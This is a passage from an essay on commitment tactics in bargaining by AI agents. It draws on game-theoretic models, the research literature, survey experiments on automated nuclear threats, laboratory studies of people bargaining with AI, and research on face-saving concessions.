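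Putnam also pointed out that strict instructions can exclude deals that both sides would have ratified. Suppose 45% of a firm's shareholders would accept deal X but prefer no deal to Y, and another 45% would accept Y but prefer no deal to X. The remaining 10% like Y best but would take X rather than nothing. Either deal would win 55% of the vote against no deal. If the shareholders choose between X and Y beforehand, Y wins. A negotiator whose mandate permits only Y will then fail to reach a deal with a partner who can accept only X.

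### When the cost of retreat is uncertain

So far, we have assumed that both firms know the cost of revoking a mandate. Vincent Crawford dropped this assumption in a 1982 model that Dutta (2011) summarises in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*. Both sides make demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each side learns its own revocation cost but not the other's, and then either holds firm or accepts the other's offer. Crawford found that when high revocation costs are unlikely, every equilibrium includes some chance of an impasse. Dutta notes that when high costs are likely, there are typically equilibria in which the parties always agree.

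Commitments are more dangerous when they are less likely to hold, and a simplified version of the model shows why. Suppose each firm can ask for 50 or 70, and that whenever the demands clash, each has a probability *q* of becoming irrevocable. If only one becomes irrevocable, the other firm takes what is left. If neither does, the firms split evenly.

If B asks for 50, A can get 50 by asking for the same. If A asks for 70 instead, it gets 70 when only its own demand sticks, nothing when both demands stick, and 50 otherwise. If each demand sticks with probability *q*, A averages 50 + 20*q* − 70*q*², which is more than 50 as long as *q* is below 2/7, or about 29%. At *q* = 20%, each firm does better to ask for 70 whatever the other asks. When both ask for 70, the talks fail 4% of the time and each firm averages 48. At *q* = 40%, asking for 70 is too risky against a firm that asks for 50, so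 the even split is stable.

This version assumes that a firm retreats whenever it can. In Crawford's model, talks can also fail because a firm with a low cost of backing down may hold out, hoping that the other's cost is low too. Principals who expect they can override their AI agents may be in this position, because each has reason to try an ambitious mandate and occasionally neither can change it in time.

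Dutta studied what happens if both sides learn each other's costs after a clash. In that case, uncertainty beforehand need not cause an impasse, and no impasse occurs if the two costs are closely enough correlated. Two firms that use the same negotiation platform, with the same procedure for overriding an agent, might have correlated costs.

In Muthoo's *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic* (1996), each side can retreat partway from its demand but loses something by doing so. The division depends on the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. Muthoo showed that under certain assumptions the game has only one equilibrium, and that a side's share rises with its marginal cost of revoking, the amount it loses by conceding a little more.

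If A loses *k*<sub>A</sub> for each point it retreats and B loses *k*<sub>B</sub>, A's share is (1 + *k*<sub>A</sub>) / (2 + *k*<sub>A</sub> + *k*<sub>B</sub>). If *k*<sub>A</sub> is 2 and *k*<sub>B</sub> is 1, A asks for 60, B asks for 40, and neither has to back down. If A asked for 70 instead, it would settle for about 63 and lose about 13 by retreating, which would leave it with 50. The model shows why a party might want to lose more by retreating, but unlike Crawford's model, it assumes that the parties can always find the appropriate settlement.

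### A mandate the other side cannot see

Suppose A's limit appears only in its agent's private instructions, and B is about to offer 30. A does best to let the agent accept, because holding to a secret limit of 70 would only lose the deal. B can work this out, so A gains nothing by claiming a limit of 70.

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether contracts that outsiders cannot observe can commit anyone. Katz's answer was no if a contract exists that solves the usual problems of motivating an agent, the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort, and everyone knows this. Hiring an agent then leaves the game's Nash equilibrium outcomes unchanged. (In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy.)

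Katz also showed that a hidden contract can bind when these conditions fail, as they typically do. Terms that a principal includes only to motivate an agent or share risk may commit the agent as a side effect. A spending cap that a firm sets to prevent fraud could work the same way. If sellers know that nearly every firm caps its AI agents' spending for security reasons, they may believe that a particular agent has a cap even without seeing it.

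Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, likewise found cases where a hidden arrangement helps the principal. The benefit depends on whether the principal gives the agent instructions or incentives, whether the game may repeat, and how likely the other side is to observe the arrangement.

Merely hiring an agent can also be informative. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) gives an example in which a proposer makes either a low offer, which gives the proposer $5 and the responder $1, or a high offer, which reverses the amounts. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder without an agent accepts the dollar, so the proposer makes the low offer.

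Now suppose the responder can hire an agent under a contract that pays the agent either for refusing low offers (a tough contract) or for accepting any offer. The proposer sees the agent but not the contract. The responder would have no reason to pay an agent just to accept a dollar, so the proposer can infer that the contract is tough. The proposer makes the high offer if the probability of a tough contract is at least 80%, and the responder gains as long as the agent costs less than $4 in total. Koçkesen and Ok acknowledge another equilibrium, in which nobody hires an agent, but argue that it rests on implausible beliefs.

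This inference is weak for AI agents because principals have many other reasons to use them. A retailer may delegate 2,000 supplier negotiations to a chatbot just to save staff time, so a supplier learns little about the chatbot's mandate from the fact that it is being used. Choosing an expensive system with a reputation for toughness would be a clearer signal.

Even a mandate that the other side could inspect may not bind. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, a commitment that is slightly costly to observe is worth no more than one that can't be observed. If B is certain that A has set a limit of 70, B has no reason to pay to check, and if B never checks, A has no reason to keep the limit. The result depends on the players being fully rational, and commitment regains its value when they make mistakes.

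### Whether software can prove its mandate

Schelling's buyer could show the seller a board resolution. An AI agent's principal could show the agent's prompt, code or weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model responds). A prompt alone is weak evidence, because the seller cannot tell whether the agent is using it or whether the principal will replace it in an hour. It may also reveal too much. A prompt that includes the buyer's $20,000 valuation of the house will undermine the $16,000 limit it was supposed to prove. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that bargain for users, estimates the harm from such a disclosure by having the other party concede according to fixed rules that depend on what the agent reveals.

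*Open-source game theory* studies players who can read each other's programs before they act. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced *program equilibrium*, in which neither player can gain by replacing their program. In the example with 100, both firms might submit a program that accepts an even split if the other program is identical to it and otherwise holds out for 70. Two copies of this program would agree on 50 each. If A instead submits a program that always demands 70, B's program detects the difference and also holds out for 70, so A gets nothing.

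A single extra space in one copy would also make both programs hold out. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) calls these early constructions brittle for this reason. Programs that try to analyse their opponents have also had problems. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), analysis was so unreliable in a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code.

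Language models are better at this kind of reading. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) found that they write programs that parse an opponent's code and adapt to it. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, the players' strategies are ordinary prose and a language model interprets them. But someone who can read a program may still not know what it will do. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) had to resolve an open problem to determine what happens when two short programs each try to prove how the other will act. The weights of a large model are much harder to interpret, and a seller who tests the model cannot try every argument that might persuade it.

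Principals may not want to reveal their agents' inner workings, and *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that requiring them to do so may be impractical. A narrower proof could be enough. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026) concludes that verifiable evidence can distinguish real restraint from cheap talk, but only within a clearly defined boundary. For example, a bank might certify that the agent's account cannot pay more than $16,000 before Friday, but the certificate would not cover the buyer's other accounts.

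### Whether the principal can change its mind

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines an AI agent's mandate as a record of authorisation that the principal creates and can revoke. Being able to revoke it is sensible for most purposes but awkward for a principal who wants to be bound. Schelling's directors could not meet for months, while the user of an AI agent can usually edit its limit in seconds. In 30% of the situations in *SovereignNegotiation-Bench*, the principal tightens the mandate partway through. A seller may wait for the principal to loosen it instead.

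The buyer could run the agent through a company that refuses to change mandates before the deadline. The seller might then approach the company, as Schelling's seller approached the third party to the bet. Schelling imagined institutions that would resist because their business depended on a reputation for never renegotiating. A large AI platform could plausibly build such a reputation, since one secret exception would make its other customers' limits less believable.

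A buyer may be able to get around a locked agent by sending a second one. Koçkesen and Ok assume that the principal and agent cannot renegotiate their contract once the game has begun, but with software the buyer doesn't need to. The buyer can leave the first agent's limit at $16,000 and send a copy with a limit of $18,000, perhaps under another name. To prevent this, the commitment has to cover the buyer and the house rather than one agent. Schelling's bet does this, because the buyer forfeits $5,000 no matter who negotiates the higher price.

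A principal who wants to make a credible threat has a reason to give up control. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that commitments may be credible only to the extent that a human cannot intervene, and that this increases the incentive to delegate to AI agents. Whether people yield to threats that no human can stop is a separate, empirical question.

### Instructions and hard limits

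The rule "Never pay more than $16,000" may be an instruction in a language model's prompt, which the model weighs against everything else in the conversation. Or it may be a *hard limit*, a check in ordinary code that blocks any contract above $16,000 regardless of the model's output.

A seller may be able to argue a buyer's model out of an instruction. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports that general-purpose models sometimes accept deals that leave them worse off than no deal. It attributes this to training that rewards fluency and agreeableness, whereas bargaining requires a model to respect numerical limits over many rounds. If sellers know this, the buyer's instruction is poor evidence of commitment, even when sellers can read it.

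A hard limit on the agent makes a commitment more convincing. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) suggests that automatic profitability checks on deals could serve as credible commitments, and that caps on bargaining rounds might also bind an agent. Both are proposals for further research, not experimental results.

A hard limit on signing does not control the model's messages. The agent might agree to $17,000 in conversation and then be unable to sign. To the seller, this would be what Putnam calls involuntary defection. Including the limit in the model's instructions makes this less likely, so a principal may want both the instruction and the hard limit.

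The seller can also look for concessions the code does not measure. Schelling observed that negotiators can escape a commitment on wages by switching to fringe benefits that have no exact wage equivalent. The house seller could accept $16,000 and ask for another $1,000 for the curtains. A cap on all payments to the seller would prevent that, but it would not stop the agent from agreeing to an inconvenient moving date. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* identifies translating a mandate into such rules as one of the first places where delegation can fail.

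### Racing to commit

If both sides can make binding commitments, each has a reason to commit first. Schelling imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" make an offer irrevocable. If the parties know each other's reservation values, whoever says the words first gets the better deal.

But both sides may commit before either hears from the other, as when Schelling's parties bargained by post. Suppose the two firms with 100 to split face this risk when deciding whether to demand 70 irrevocably. A firm that commits alone gets 70 and leaves the other 30. If both wait, each gets 50, and if both commit, neither gets anything. These payoffs are the same as in the earlier example with free revocation, so if both firms randomize, the talks again fail 16% of the time. The risk of failure discourages some commitments but not all.

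Schelling added that a party benefits from being unable to receive messages if the other side knows this, because nobody can then deter it by committing first. An AI agent can make a commitment in a fraction of a second, and its principal can fix a demand before knowing who the other party will be. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* uses Daniel Kokotajlo's term *commitment race* for the danger that actors will make incompatible commitments in this way. The party that spent the least time finding out what the other side could accept would win such a race.

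Agents may be able to avoid the race by making more flexible commitments. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, divides the process into two phases. In the bargaining phase, each agent follows a program that determines what it demands and what it does if the talks fail. Before that phase, an agent can commit to restrictions on its program, open or close channels for learning about the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking and developing new abilities.

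An agent can restrict itself only partly. It might hand over its later decisions to a successor that follows a particular theory of rational choice or has a surrogate goal, which is a harmless extra goal for others to threaten. The agent can then put off choosing an exact demand until it knows more.

The program can also be conditional. One of DiGiovanni's examples demands everything if it can prove that the other program would eventually accept, and otherwise insists on at least half. Two such programs can agree on an even split, because neither would accept less than half, so neither can prove that the other would give in. But this program will end up in conflict with one that always demands 70 percent.

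Closing a channel serves the same purpose as being unreachable in Schelling's essay. Suppose agent A wants to adopt a sophisticated conditional program but cannot yet prove that it has done so. Agent B could meanwhile commit to a high demand, but this is worthwhile only if news of that commitment would influence A. By refusing to receive the news, A removes B's reason to commit. DiGiovanni acknowledges the risk that B will try the same thing.

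The model does not assume that the agents reach an equilibrium. This matters because estimates such as the 16% above require each side to correctly predict how often the other commits. Agents that underestimate each other's determination could fail to agree much more often. DiGiovanni does assume that every commitment is fully credible and that the agents have no private information, so the model leaves out the problem of proving a mandate.

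### Choosing an agent is itself a game

Principals make strategic choices before their agents meet. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* treats a model's capability, provider and configuration as separate decisions that a principal has to get right. The best choice may depend on the other principal's choice, as it did when both firms gave their agents a minimum of 70.

*Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2026) analyses this choice as a game in its own right. In one example, two parties choose between expensive and cheap models, and the second party can also add a tool that looks up market prices. The tool makes bargaining more efficient but shifts power towards its owner. In the only equilibrium, both parties choose cheap models, the second adds the tool, and each gets a payoff of 3.90. Both would do better with expensive models and no tool, at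 3.91 and 4.23, but each could then gain by changing its choice.

If a platform bans the tool, the parties still choose cheap models, and their payoffs become 4.62 and 3.85. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second party loses slightly. A principal might therefore resist a rule that increases the combined gains if it removes that principal's advantage.

Madmon and Tennenholtz also used existing data from bargaining games between 13 language models. When both principals could choose any model, the only equilibrium paired Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Restricting both to Google's Gemini models increased the combined payoff by about 11%, but only if the platform also excluded the older Gemini 1.5 Flash. Otherwise there was a second equilibrium, which was worse than having no restriction. Recommending pairs of models, and offering vouchers to principals who followed the recommendations,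 increased the combined payoff by about 30%. The vouchers cost about 10% of the original combined payoff.

These percentages are calculated from average scores, not observed in a market where principals chose their agents, and newer models could produce a different equilibrium. But the method could also apply to mandates. A platform that let principals choose between revocable and irrevocable limits could estimate how often each combination ends in an impasse, then decide whether to offer irrevocable limits.

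## How people respond to threats carried out by machines

A limit that nobody can lift helps a principal only if the other side gives in. Game theory predicts it will, but people often refuse deals that would benefit them, and they may treat a machine differently from a person. The most direct evidence comes from a setting much more frightening than a house sale.

### A nuclear threat over Estonia

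*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) asked British politicians and members of the public how they would respond if a computer controlled the launch of Russian nuclear weapons. A state that fires a nuclear weapon at another nuclear power risks its own destruction, so its enemies may doubt that any leader would do it. A computer does not take retaliation into account unless someone programs it to. Giving it the launch decision is therefore an extreme way of tying hands, although people still have to build the system, turn it on and leave it on.

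The scenario is set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to defend. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin would make the final decision to launch. In the other, Russia's AI systems would launch automatically when its early-warning systems detected a NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order, and in the second, the automated system is on.

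Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this red line. They also rated how strongly they would support or oppose Britain helping to cross it. The table shows how the answers changed when the threat was automated.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of respondents | 800 | about 1,060 | 117 |
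| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | higher | no significant difference (about 39% in both versions) |
| Support for crossing the line | lower | no significant difference | 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | over 13 points higher | higher | no significant difference |

In the first study, 20% of respondents strongly opposed crossing the line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when Putin would decide. But 42% to 47% still supported crossing it, depending on the version. Schwartz and Horowitz attribute this support partly to Britain's promise to Estonia and partly to a belief that Russia was bluffing.

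The second study left out the sentences that said whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, since a real system might include an override. Respondents still found the automated threat more credible. They were also somewhat less willing to cross the line, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

The Members of Parliament (MPs) read both versions, in random order. A nine-point difference among 117 MPs is about ten people. The MPs thought Russia equally likely to carry out either threat. In a later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call the changes they found "meaningful but modest".

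### Why the MPs were readier to retreat

Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for why automation made MPs more willing to back down from a threat they found no more credible.

One possible explanation is uncertainty. An MP might be fairly confident of the 39% figure when Putin decides but have little idea how an untried machine would behave, and nobody can reason with a computer during the crisis. Some MPs may therefore have preferred the certain harm of retreat to a small chance of catastrophe. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is safer because the loss from wrongly disbelieving would be infinite.

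This explanation needs an extra assumption. If an MP thinks the true chance of a launch is equally likely to be 19% or 59%, the average is still 39%. The additional uncertainty therefore matters only if the MP dislikes not knowing the odds, which economists call *ambiguity aversion*, or expects a worse war. MPs might well expect a worse war, because Putin could decide to stop after one weapon, while a computer might continue.

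The other, political explanation is that MPs who abandon Estonia have to justify it to voters, which may be easier if they can point to an unprecedented automated system rather than another threat from Putin. Ordinary respondents do not have to win an election, so they would have less need of new information as an excuse for retreat.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying whether voters know about the automation. Putin's nuclear threat would be public in every version. Some MPs would read that Putin had announced the automated system on television, and others that intelligence agencies had discovered it and would keep it secret. A third group would read that Putin controlled the launch. If the MPs want an excuse, automation should affect their answers only when they can mention it in public. If they are uncertain about the machine, a secret system should affect their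 answers about as much as a public one. The researchers would need to make the secret and public systems equally believable. They could also ask each MP for the lowest and highest plausible chance of a launch, to see whether automation widens the range.

They could also vary what MPs read about public opinion. *Atomic Responsiveness* (Herzog, 2025) describes such an experiment with British parliamentarians and with British and American officials. Participants were notably more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a non-nuclear adversary when they read that the public strongly supported it. In the Estonian scenario, MPs who read that voters already favoured retreat would not need an excuse, so the political explanation predicts that automation would affect them less.

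Either experiment would probably need more than 117 MPs. Some of the nine-point difference may also be chance, since the second public study was about nine times as large and found no significant effect on the same question. Reading both versions may also have made the MPs feel they ought to answer differently, though they would then probably have changed their estimates of credibility too.

### Fear of accidents

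Respondents in both public samples thought an automated system was more likely to launch by mistake, even if NATO stayed out of Estonia. Schwartz and Horowitz note that this could help the threatener, because a target that fears an accident has more reason to back down.

Automating the launch decision could also weaken the threat. NATO's reason to respect the red line depends on how much crossing it would *increase* the chance of a launch. Suppose people think that, when Putin decides, the chance is 50% if NATO crosses the line and 25% if it does not. Adding the increases from the first study gives about 62% and 38%. The gap narrows from 25 points to 24, so someone who wanted only to avoid a launch would have no more reason to respect the line than before.

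Respondents in that study nevertheless became more opposed to crossing it. They may have expected NATO's aircraft to set off false alarms, or hoped that Russia would turn the system off once NATO backed down. Or they may have reacted to how frightening the situation was without comparing the two risks.

A threatener also faces the risk of an accident. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system wrongly indicated that American missiles were approaching. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, believed it was a false alarm and did not report it to his superiors. A fully automatic system would have had no officer to make that judgment. The public's fears could make such systems unpopular, but MPs did not share those fears to a significant extent, so politicians may be less reluctant to adopt automation than their voters would like.

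### Perimeter and the problem of secrecy

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, that came closer to automatic retaliation. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once someone activated it, Perimeter used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it still had a communications link to the Soviet leadership. If the link was dead, it transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

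Perimeter was therefore only semi-automatic, because the official to whom it gave launch authority could still refuse. Other parts of nuclear command involve even less delegation. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) lists automated early warning, rapid retargeting and rockets that transmit launch codes to missile silos, all of which help people make or carry out a decision. The house buyer's agent is likewise semi-automatic if it refuses to exceed $16,000 but refers the seller to the buyer, whom the seller can still hope to persuade.

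The Soviet Perimeter system was meant to ensure retaliation even if an American attack killed the country's leaders. A secret system could do that, but it could not deter the attack, because an enemy unaware of the system would plan as if it did not exist.

Announcing an automated system may not make a threat credible either. Schwartz and Horowitz note that a state is unlikely to publish the system's code, since an enemy might find a weakness in it. The state also has a reason to bluff, because it could gain the benefits of automation without risking an accident. In the experiments, intelligence agencies confirmed that the system existed, which largely removed this problem. If respondents had thought there was only an even chance that it existed, the 12-point increase in credibility might have been closer to six. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a threat can still work when the target only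 partly believes it.

### Bargaining with a machine in the laboratory

For *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) recruited 78 people at the University of Osaka to play ten rounds of a bargaining game for small amounts of real money. They played against either another participant or OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4.

In each round, the players had up to three stages to divide 100 points. The first player made an offer, which the second could accept or counter. The first player could then accept the counteroffer or make a final offer. If the second player rejected the final offer, both got nothing. Points lost value at each stage. At the second stage, each point was worth 0.6 to the first player and 0.4 to the second, and at the third stage, 0.36 and 0.16.

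Players who cared only about their own earnings would agree immediately on 84 points for the first player and 16 for the second. At the final stage, the first player could keep virtually everything, which would be worth 36. To avoid that stage, the second player would have to offer 60 points at the second stage (60 × 0.6 = 36), keeping 40 points worth 16. The first player would therefore need to offer only 16 at the start, but almost nobody offered that little.

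In one condition, the AI's points had no effect on anyone's pay. In another, a participant had a 50% chance of receiving what an AI agent in the same role had earned against someone else, so taking points from the AI could mean taking money from a person. In the table, an "unequal" offer gave the responder fewer than 50 points.

| | Human opponent | AI opponent | AI opponent whose earnings could go to a person |
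|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer by people | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Equal splits offered by people | 27 of 130 | 9 of 130 | 11 of 130 |
| Unequal opening offers that people accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| Rounds that ended without agreement | 11 of 130 | 5 of 260 | 0 of 260 |

People conceded less to the AI than to a person when they made the opening offer, but they were about equally willing to accept an unequal offer from either. In the last five rounds, however, they accepted unequal offers more readily from the AI. Fu and colleagues suggest that experienced players came to see low offers from people as deliberately unfair. This fits the finding in *AI-induced indifference* that people blame an AI less than a human for an unfair allocation.

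The AI's opening offer was nearly always 40 points. Rejecting it could not earn a player more, because after the delay even all 100 points would have been worth only 40. Yet people rejected 18 of the 130 opening offers from the AI whose earnings went to nobody. Each time, they gave up money to deny the AI points, making a counteroffer that would have left them worse off than accepting.

Agreement was almost universal when a person might receive the AI's earnings. The table shows too few failures for firm conclusions, and each condition had only 26 participants, but the difference in acceptance between the two AI conditions was statistically significant. People did not make more generous offers when a person might benefit. Fu and colleagues suspect that the first player's strong position in this game outweighed any concern for that person. They also note that the agent in their study received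 only the rules, whereas firms would tune a commercial agent.

In a much larger experiment, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, had ChatGPT make decisions for real people. In a game with a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, participants offered about 6% less when they knew ChatGPT would respond for the other person. The lowest offer they would accept was also slightly higher on average when it came from ChatGPT (4.17) than from a human (4.12). When participants could not tell whether ChatGPT was involved, they treated the other side much as they treated a human, even though they expected others to delegate to ChatGPT.

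Other experiments have produced mixed results on how people respond to low offers from machines. *Inequity Aversion Toward AI Counterparts* reports that people were more likely to reject a disadvantageous offer from an AI than from a human, and felt worse after receiving one. In *Ultimatum Bargaining*, Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues found that people generally treated algorithms and humans alike, but were more willing to give up money when a human would receive the algorithm's earnings. In *For What It's Worth*, an experiment with 480 participants, Fu and colleagues report that many responders who could choose their opponent preferred a human even when this cost them money.

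People are therefore not reliably more willing to accept a low offer from a machine than from a person. The evidence that people offer less to machines is more consistent, which puts a principal at a disadvantage if their agent waits for the other side to make the first offer.

### A machine that penalises itself

In these games, an offer was final only when the rules made it final. Guerra, Lavie and Turrini (2025), in *Information-Signaling in Pre-Trial Bargaining*, tested how people respond to a machine that binds itself. In their online experiment, some participants played the buyer of a defective phone in a legal dispute with a robot seller programmed to play rationally. The defect was worth either 150 or 50 points, and only the seller knew which. The seller made one settlement offer. If the buyer refused it, each side paid 30 points for a trial and the seller also paid the buyer the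 full value of the defect.

In one condition, the seller could also promise to give the value of the defect to a research fund if the buyer refused. A seller with a 150-point defect would risk losing 330 points this way, so a low offer with this penalty attached is evidence that the defect is worth only 50. If it is, the buyer would get 20 points from a trial after costs.

The robot offered exactly 20 whenever the defect was worth 50. Buyers accepted 13.9% of these offers when no penalty was available and 19.4% when the robot attached one. Fully rational buyers would have accepted about 68% of the offers with a penalty, so the commitment helped far less than theory predicted.

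Making the penalty available also made buyers less likely to accept a penalty-free offer. Whenever the defect was worth 150, the robot offered 120 with no penalty attached. Buyers accepted 92% of these offers when no penalty was available, but only 86% when the robot could have attached one. They seem to have taken the missing penalty as a bad sign. If negotiation platforms let principals lock their agents' limits, a buyer who chose not to use the lock might likewise look weak or evasive, even with a generous offer. Principals who would prefer to stay flexible could then feel pressure to lock their limits.

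These buyers faced only robot sellers, so the experiment does not show whether a machine's commitment is more persuasive than a person's.

### From Estonia to a house sale

Automation can add the most credibility to a threat that would otherwise be hard to believe. A house buyer's threat to walk away is usually believable already, so a locked agent would probably add less.

People also risk much less by defying a machine in commerce than in a nuclear crisis. MPs who defied Russia's threat would have risked a nuclear attack on Britain. A seller who would accept $15,000 loses $1,000 by refusing the agent's offer of $16,000, and may think that worth it to avoid giving in to software. The participants in Osaka who rejected 40 points risked 1,600 yen. A principal who bargains with thousands of people should expect some of them to refuse out of irritation, even if the limit is credible.

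The automated threat in the nuclear experiments both introduced a computer and removed anyone who could relent, so the experiments also leave open which change people responded to. When Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentences about who made the final decision, the effect on willingness to cross the line was no longer significant. This may mean that the loss of human control matters more, although the difference between the two studies could be chance. A bargaining experiment could test this directly by varying whether a person or an AI agent announces a final price, and whether the seller is told that the buyer can still change it or that nobody can. If only irrevocability matters, a human agent with a mandate nobody can change would work as well as software.

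A firm whose agent makes low offers may gain more by mentioning the people it represents than by proving that its limit is fixed. Acceptance rose by about 12 points in Osaka when the AI's earnings could go to a person, compared with less than six when the robot seller attached a penalty, though the games were too different for an exact comparison. But the more a firm emphasizes these people, the harder it will be to claim later that a failed ultimatum came only from the software.

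## How a negotiator can give way without losing face

When a firm position fails, most people give a reason for changing course or wait for somebody else to suggest the deal, rather than admit that they were bluffing. A *face-saving exit* is a way of conceding that reduces the loss of standing.

Suppose a dealer in used catering equipment has an AI agent sell an espresso machine on a marketplace where other customers can read the messages. The agent has announced a final price of $900. The buyer has offered $800 and thinks the machine is worth $850 at most. If they don't agree, the dealer's only other option is to sell it to a wholesaler for $820, so the agent should accept $850 if it can't get more.

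### Face, resolve and money

The sociologist Goffman (1967), in *Interaction Ritual*, defined *face* as "the positive social value a person effectively claims for himself" through the line that others think he has taken. A *line* is the pattern of words and behaviour that expresses someone's view of the situation and of the people in it, including themselves. Goffman observed that once a person takes a line, everyone present builds on it, and the person becomes more or less stuck with it. The agent's line is that the dealer will not change a price once it has been called final.

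Accepting $850 costs the dealer $50 compared with the announced price. It may also damage the dealer's *reputation for resolve*, which is how firmly other people expect the dealer to hold a position next time. If ten later customers read the messages and each gets $50 off as a result, the dealer loses another $500. Face, by contrast, is about the present encounter. A dealer who is about to retire has no use for a reputation for resolve but may still hate to look foolish. *The role of face in the decision not to negotiate* (2010) treats this kind of threat to face as a social cost of negotiating, separate from the value of the deal.

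An excuse can save face without protecting a negotiator's reputation for holding firm. If the agent writes "since you're a regular customer, I'll make an exception", nobody looks foolish, but regular customers now know that a $900 price can drop to $850.

An AI agent may not care about losing face, but the dealer it represents can still lose face if customers treat the agent's words as the dealer's own. The buyer can lose face too. Goffman noted that people usually go to some trouble to protect each other's face, and that street salesmen exploit this by putting themselves in a position where they will lose face unless the customer buys. Some customers then buy to spare the salesman embarrassment. A dealer who sells through software probably shouldn't rely on customers doing the same.

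### What people give up to avoid looking weak

In 1968 the psychologist Bert Brown had an accomplice exploit participants in a bargaining game. An audience then told some participants that they had looked foolish and weak, and told others who had done just as badly that they had looked good. The humiliated participants were more likely to retaliate, and did so more severely, even though they had to give up gains to do it.

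In 1971, Johnson's *Compliance, deterrent threats, and the need to save face* described Brown's result and added a test with 20 male students. Each student raced an opponent to goals on a map, worth 3,000, 1,000 or 300 points, and the points determined his pay. The opponent, an accomplice of the experimenter, sent a note threatening to fine him 3,000 points if he went to the most valuable goal. If the opponent carried out the threat, a student who defied it would have nothing left even if he won the race, but he could freely take the 1,000-point goal.

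When a man plotted the moves on a wall map, nine of the ten students gave way immediately. Johnson expected students to be more concerned about their image when an attractive woman plotted the moves. In that group, only two of the ten gave way immediately, four gave way later and four never did. Johnson concluded that these students took the threat as a personal attack rather than a move in an economic game. The groups were tiny, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

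In *Mediation as an aid to face saving in negotiation*, Pruitt and Johnson (1970) had 96 undergraduates negotiate, and a mediator suggested settling halfway between the two positions. The suggestion produced substantial concessions. It also relieved the sense of personal weakness that usually comes with conceding, especially for negotiators who were torn about whether to concede. A negotiator who accepts the halfway point from a mediator hasn't given in to the opponent, even though the number would be the same if the opponent had suggested it.

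Expecting a mediator can make negotiators less willing to give way. Johnson and Tullar (1972), in *Style of third party intervention, face-saving and bargaining behavior*, compared negotiators who expected various kinds of outside intervention with others who expected none. When the need to save face was high, those who expected none were more conciliatory. One plausible reason is that negotiators who expect a mediator save their concessions until the mediator asks for them.

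### New facts

A negotiator can use a new fact to make backing down look like good judgement, by claiming that the position was right when they announced it but is wrong now.

Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz tested this in 2012 with an American president who threatened to intervene in a war and then stayed out because of new information. Levy and colleagues report that 39% of respondents approved, compared with 33% for a president who had stayed out from the beginning, a difference that could be due to chance. Levy and colleagues then used the same excuse in their own survey:

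| The president | Percentage approving |
|---|---|
| Stayed out from the beginning | 51 |
| Threatened, then backed down without explanation | 29 |
| Threatened, then backed down because of new information | 65 |

A president who cited new information to justify backing down was 36 points more popular than one who backed down without an excuse, and 14 points more popular than one who had never made a threat. The president cited intelligence that the war was not in America's interest and agreement among military experts that the country should stay out. In a follow-up survey that tested these separately, each reduced the penalty for backing down by itself, and the intelligence seemed to help slightly more.

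However, respondents read in the survey itself that the president had received the information, so they had no reason to wonder, as real audiences do, whether he had made it up. The 36 points therefore measure the value of an excuse that people believe.

The dealer's agent could write, "The same model sold here for $860 this morning, so we can now accept $850." This explains the change, but other customers could also use it to work out what the machines are worth. Citing a fact about this machine alone would reveal less. If the dealer's technician finds a scratch on the casing, the agent can take $50 off for it. The next customer, whose machine has no scratch, can't tell from that discount whether $900 is really final.

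### The principal's interest

An excuse can reduce the penalty for backing down even if it contains no new facts. In *Is There a Trump Effect?*, Evers, Fisher and Schaaf ran an experiment during the 2016 presidential transition in which the leader who backed down was Donald Trump, Barack Obama or just "The President". Republicans and Democrats punished Trump equally for backing down. Both Trump and Obama could reduce the penalty by saying that retreat was "in America's interest". Even Democrats, who doubted Trump's credibility, accepted this excuse from him.

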